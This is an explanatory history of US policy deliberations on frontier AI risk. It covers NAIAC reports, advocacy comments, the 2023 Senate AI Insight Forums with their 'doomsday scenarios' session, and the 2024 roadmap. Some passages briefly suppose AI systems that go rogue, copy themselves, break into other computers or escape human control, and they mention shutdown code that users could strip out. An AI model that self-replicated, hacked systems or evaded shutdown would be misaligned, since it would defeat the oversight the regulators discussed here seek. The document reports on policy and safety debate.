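Neither the main text of the Year 1 report nor the four members' statement has much on frontier risk. The members mentioned existential risk twice, once in a list of research topics and once as a risk that international agreements might help reduce. They did not assess progress toward AGI, although it was on the list of topics Congress had given them. Even Clark, whose company was building frontier models, wrote his individual statement about measurement ("You can't manage what you can't measure"). The proposal closest to addressing frontier risk was for an observatory to track advances in AI, which would at least have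 shown the government how fast capabilities were growing.

The committee's AI Futures working group held a public hearing on August 3, 2023. In his *NAIAC written statement* for the hearing, Yoshua Bengio (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, expected misuse of AI to pose direct threats to democracy and national security within one to three years. He wrote that loss of control might follow in as little as five years, though he stressed the great uncertainty. He recommended regulation that can adapt quickly, talks with China on common standards, open research on AI safety, and classified research on countermeasures against rogue AI systems.

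NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI*, published in October 2023, covers much of this. It lists bioweapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts unpredictably among the possible catastrophic risks, and discusses the division between open and classified research. It notes that experts disagree about whether superhuman AI is feasible and whether the risks should be called catastrophic. Its possible remedies go well beyond anything in the Year 1 report. They include licensing for some AI systems, third-party verification, "kill switches", and making some of the voluntary commitments AI companies made that July mandatory.

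However, the members presented these as suggestions from experts and did not endorse licensing or kill switches as the committee's own policy. NIST classes the document as "non-decisional". Some of the sourcing is thin. The footnote for the concern that advanced AI could act in ways its developers don't understand leads to a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics.

In the same month, the committee issued a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). Its members said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out consideration of AI's benefits. Taken literally, that is hard to object to, since a government can work on both kinds of risk. But the members did not also warn against letting concern about existing harms crowd out work on severe future ones.

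Two formal recommendations from October 2023 also concern safety: "Generative AI Away from the Frontier" and "Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems". The first, as its title indicates, is about models other than the most capable ones. In November the committee recommended a system for reporting adverse events involving AI, and in December it made a recommendation on NIST's new AI Safety Institute.

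The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on catastrophic risk, asked for much more. In its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), dated October 18, director Thomas Larsen argued that AI could threaten national security within three to ten years. The computing power used to train advanced systems was growing about 4.2-fold a year, and AI was already automating parts of AI research. He thought these trends could produce very large jumps in capability over a few months.

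Larsen wanted a federal office for frontier risks. Companies would need a license from it before developing or deploying a new frontier model, and it could pause dangerous projects in an emergency. He also proposed a registry of advanced chips, arguing that nobody can build powerful AI without them, and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human systems until adequate safety techniques exist. He thought voluntary standards would fail because some companies would not adopt them and all had a financial incentive to keep scaling. The Chamber's commissioners had reached the opposite conclusion about self-regulation seven months earlier, but they were mostly thinking of applications like hiring software.

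### The 2024 findings on AI safety

NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and on March 5, 2024, the NAIAC heard from fifteen experts on what such an institute should do. The NAIAC published the resulting document, *AI Safety* (2024), in May. Six members helped prepare it, including Montgomery and two from the group of four, Haven and O'Sullivan.

The members defined safety broadly, as advancing AI's benefits while minimizing harms and outcomes that society does not want. They treated it as a property of a "sociotechnical system", meaning the technology, the organizations that build and use it, and the society around them. They compared AI with the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907, and with Chernobyl, where organizational failures mattered as well as engineering. A language model can work as designed and still do harm if a criminal uses it to write phishing messages.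 This definition covers risks ranging from bias in simple decision software to mass-casualty weapons.

The members wrote little about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. They said that people in the AI safety community anticipate such risks and that preparing for them is part of the work. They also recorded a debate about "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what someone could already do with, say, a search engine. The debate covers both advanced models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

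They leaned toward the skeptics in the wider disagreement, calling the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative" and citing two of the fifteen witnesses, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. They described alignment research as intuitively sensible but hard to measure. They did not mention loss of control by name, which Bengio had raised nine months earlier.

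The committee recommended that the AI Safety Institute develop evaluation standards covering near-term and long-term risks, simple systems and frontier models, and technical failures and effects on society. It also recommended that the government use its existing safety practices, such as impact assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), while funding research to improve them. The members particularly wanted funding for tests that involve people and institutions. According to research they cited, 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked only at what the system could do.

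The broad definition helps keep the institute from ignoring harms people already suffer. But it sets no priorities, and a new institute cannot do everything at once. The members responded to the weak evidence on catastrophic risks by asking for more research. They did not recommend requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, nor did they address licensing.

### After January 2025

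By May 2024 the committee had shrunk to 23 members, and Bajraktari, Chakraborty and Pasquale were no longer listed as members. Its last publications in NIST's list are from October 2024. NIST now keeps that list under the heading "Archived Information". Nearly all the links go to Internet Archive copies of pages from ai.gov, the White House's AI site, from January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office.

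The original members' three-year terms would have ended in spring 2025. Congress evidently expected the committee to continue, because the act calls for a report at least every three years. It is unclear whether the commerce secretary appointed anyone to replace them, or whether the NAIAC or a successor was advising the government in 2026.

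## The Senate AI Insight Forums of 2023

The Insight Forums were a series of meetings with invited guests, not a commission. Schumer ran them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The guests changed at nearly every session, and they did not vote or sign a report. The four senators wrote up their own conclusions in May 2024.

Schumer announced the series in June 2023 with his "SAFE Innovation Framework". SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. According to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press, Schumer argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not be enough for AI. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses such as lending and health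 care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk, and national security.

### Who came

*2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) puts the number of guests at 165. Miller's lists for the nine sessions add up to the same figure, so the total counts repeat guests, such as former NSCAI chair Eric Schmidt, once for each session they attended.

After six sessions, Miller counted 108 guests, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities. Industry's share was about 41%, almost the same as on the Chamber's commission. But the mix varied a lot between sessions; at the workforce session, for example, five of the 15 guests came from unions. The table sorts the guests at three other sessions by main affiliation. For the first session, it leaves out nine people on the senators' list who seem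 to have come as deputies or colleagues of the 22 main guests.

| Affiliation | First session | Long-term risk | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Trade associations | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Retired officials and officers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 17 | 21 |

The first session included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. Miller put technology companies' share of the attendees at around 60%. This is higher than the share in the table, which counts Schmidt under the nonprofit he chaired.

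Miller thought the national security session was perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Only two of its 21 guests came from civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one came from a union of federal engineers and technical staff. Schumer mentioned China eight times in his short opening remarks and asked Schmidt the first questions. Most of the technology companies asked for more public money, and many wanted the government to "make big bets on AI". Matthew Biggs, the union's president, replied that spending billions of taxpayers' dollars required strict oversight. The two civil society groups objected that security agencies were exempt from many safeguards that apply to the rest of the government.

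The official guest list includes nobody from the Chamber and none of its commissioners. Some of the commissioners' employers sent other people. IBM's chief executive attended the first session, and staff from Brookings, the American Enterprise Institute and Carnegie Mellon attended later ones. Business lobbies with a narrower membership also took part, including the Information Technology Industry Council and the Consumer Technology Association.

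The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) made its case by letter instead, sending nine recommendations to every member of Congress on September 14, the day after the first session. It asked for a new assistant secretary of commerce to coordinate AI policy, an inventory of the laws that already apply to AI, a national research resource, more visas for skilled workers and more money for the patent office. The letter cited the commission's five pillars. The recommendation closest to safety was about fraud using deepfakes and cloned voices, and none dealt with frontier risk. Adam Thierer, the commissioner from the R Street Institute, had written to two senators on September 12, and his letter is in the U.S. Senate record of a separate, public hearing.

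### The dispute over closed doors

More than 65 senators came to the first session, but they could not ask questions, and the organizers kept the press out. Seddiq reports in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had objected beforehand that the session gave technology companies a chance "to lobby Congress without anybody to push back against them". After attending, she called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws. One guest, Clément Delangue of the AI company Hugging Face, also said the guest list might not be the most representative.

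Heinrich replied that the senators were committed to hearing a range of views, and Schumer promised that the series as a whole would be balanced. The senators later wrote that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom talk to each other. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh session, told Lazzaro that meeting in private had helped because no senator was trying to create a partisan moment for television.

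Warren's prediction that nobody would push back was too strong, since three union presidents and the heads of two civil rights organizations attended. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because the senators published guest lists, their own opening and closing remarks, and many of the guests' written statements, but no transcript of the discussion. For instance, several people told Miller that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of speaking time at the session on high-impact uses. Outsiders can't check this or find out how he answered the labor leader who challenged him.

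### The session on "doomsday scenarios"

On the morning of December 6, the senators held a session called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) set aside one hour for long-term risks and one for possible solutions. According to Miller, only two senators besides the hosts attended.

The guests included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, two companies that build frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to the NAIAC that summer, also attended, as did Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Two other guests, Amanda Ballantyne and Janet Haven, were among the four NAIAC members who had written the separate statement on rights.

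Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, asked to reverse the burden of proof for AI systems that might be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to show that such a system was safe before fully training it, much as a drug company must prove that a new medicine is safe. Because nobody knows exactly what a system can do before it exists, regulators would use the computing power needed to train it as a rough guide to whether it needs registration and control. A regulator would also be able to turn a system off, since its developer might be malicious or might be earning too much from a dangerous system to do so. Bengio also wanted several publicly funded nonprofit labs in different democracies, so that if one lab's system went rogue, the others could help defend against it.

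*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) put the same burden on developers but applied it before release. Because "safe" is too vague for a law, Russell proposed starting with a few "red lines". Developers would have to prove that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Regulators would remove any system that crossed a line from the market. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

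Probably no developer could have supplied the proofs in 2023, since Russell wrote that the inner workings of large language models are "largely impossible to understand". He seems to have accepted this, because he hoped the rule would push companies into research on predictable systems, but until then it could have kept most chatbots off the market. He also wrote that users can easily strip the safety training out of open-source models, so they could presumably remove the shutdown code as well.

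In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) wrote that today's systems pose no existential threat, but that building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment would most likely end in human extinction. He wanted a federal office with the power to license frontier development. Until it existed, he wanted companies to have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which could halt a project in an emergency. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies to report test results, but Bourgon pointed out that it did not clearly require them to run any tests, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing. He also wanted an international coalition that would keep advanced chips in monitored data centers and make no exceptions for militaries. Later the same day, defense companies asked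 the senators for help adopting AI faster.

Others thought the danger was exaggerated. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023), a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, described AI as having many beneficial uses and "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, noted that people have often claimed that breakthroughs were beyond human control. She told Miller that she put the risk from AGI in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm, and AI has no such natural test.

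Schumer began the discussion by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that AGI would end in disaster or go well. Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He told Miller that several guests answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Some guests raised the suspicion that companies like OpenAI were encouraging alarm so that regulation would keep out competitors, but attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed this.

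The sharper disagreement was about priorities. Okezue Bell of Fidutam, a civil society group, argued that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into large-scale risks, so addressing them now would also help with those later risks. That may be true of disinformation, but it's less clear how addressing these problems would help with a model that assists in making a pathogen.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said that AI poses "both immediate and long-term risks" if left unchecked. He told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Rounds said it was time for the Senate's committees to step in.

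The Chamber's report, published nine months earlier, had little on frontier risk. Lack of access to experts doesn't explain this, because the commissioners had also heard from OpenAI and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. By December the debate had changed, and the senators asked directly about catastrophe.

The proposals at the risk session also conflicted with the commission's use-based framework, because Bengio, Russell and Bourgon wanted requirements on the models themselves, enforced by an outside authority. IBM, one of the companies at the forums, defended the commission's view. Seddiq reported that before the first session, IBM's research director, Dario Gil, said that rules should focus on the end use of AI and that IBM opposed any licensing of the underlying models.

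### The May 2024 roadmap

On May 15, 2024, the four senators published a 31-page policy roadmap as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. It advised the Senate's committees, which would have to write any bills. Its firmest proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI, the figure the NSCAI recommended in 2021. The senators wanted to reach that level as soon as possible, with emergency funding to close the gap. They reported that every guest at the innovation session had supported spending at that level or above.

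The Chamber's commissioners would have agreed with much of the rest. The senators wanted agencies to apply existing law to AI and committees to look for gaps in it. They also supported work on commercial auditing standards, which the commissioners had said were missing.

On frontier risk, however, they went further than the commission had:

- They encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fall short of industry standards.
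- They asked committees to consider rules based on what a system is capable of. Such rules could cover a general-purpose model that helps with pathogens, a case the Chamber's use-based tiers mostly miss.
- They wanted a framework for deciding when the law should require evaluation before deployment.
- They asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how large the risks are, and then develop a policy.
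- They suggested working out when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. The Chamber's commissioners had briefly made a similar comparison.

None of this amounts to the licensing, off-switches or reversed burden of proof that guests had requested in December. The senators mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" ideas, but they included a specific figure in the spending proposal.

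### Reactions and results

The Chamber was mostly pleased with the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the Chamber, listed four areas of agreement: the research resource, the search for legal gaps, funding for the CHIPS and Science Act, and skilled immigration. He was concerned that the roadmap lacked a cohesive international strategy and did not explain how the government would get the expertise it needed. He did not comment on the proposals about frontier risk.

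*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) documented much more negative reactions from civil society groups. Haven called the roadmap "a warmed-over white paper". Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in it, twice in the appendix. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, was less critical, saying the process had been useful for educating senators and welcoming the support for a privacy law.

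People concerned with frontier risk were divided over the roadmap. The Future of Life Institute, whose president had attended the innovation session, complained that companies were still racing to build riskier systems "without meaningful guardrails or oversight". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the roadmap an important step forward. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, thought the senators had already conceded too much to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", and singled out the roadmap's ideas about export controls and classification.

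The critics were right that the roadmap was far more specific about spending than about protection. The charge of stalling is harder to judge. Schumer said in November 2023 that legislation was months away, and most of it never came, but that doesn't show that delay was the purpose.

The senators' roadmap cited the CREATE AI Act, which would have put the research resource into law, and the Future of AI Innovation Act. Congress passed neither bill before its term ended in January 2025. It also did not pass a comprehensive privacy law or provide the $32 billion. Republicans then took control of the Senate, and Schumer lost his power to decide which bills reached the floor.

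The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the clearest case of a proposal that became law. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The senators had supported considering such legislation, but so had many others. Companies promised outside audits of frontier models in December 2026, but these are voluntary and don't rest on a law that came out of the forums.
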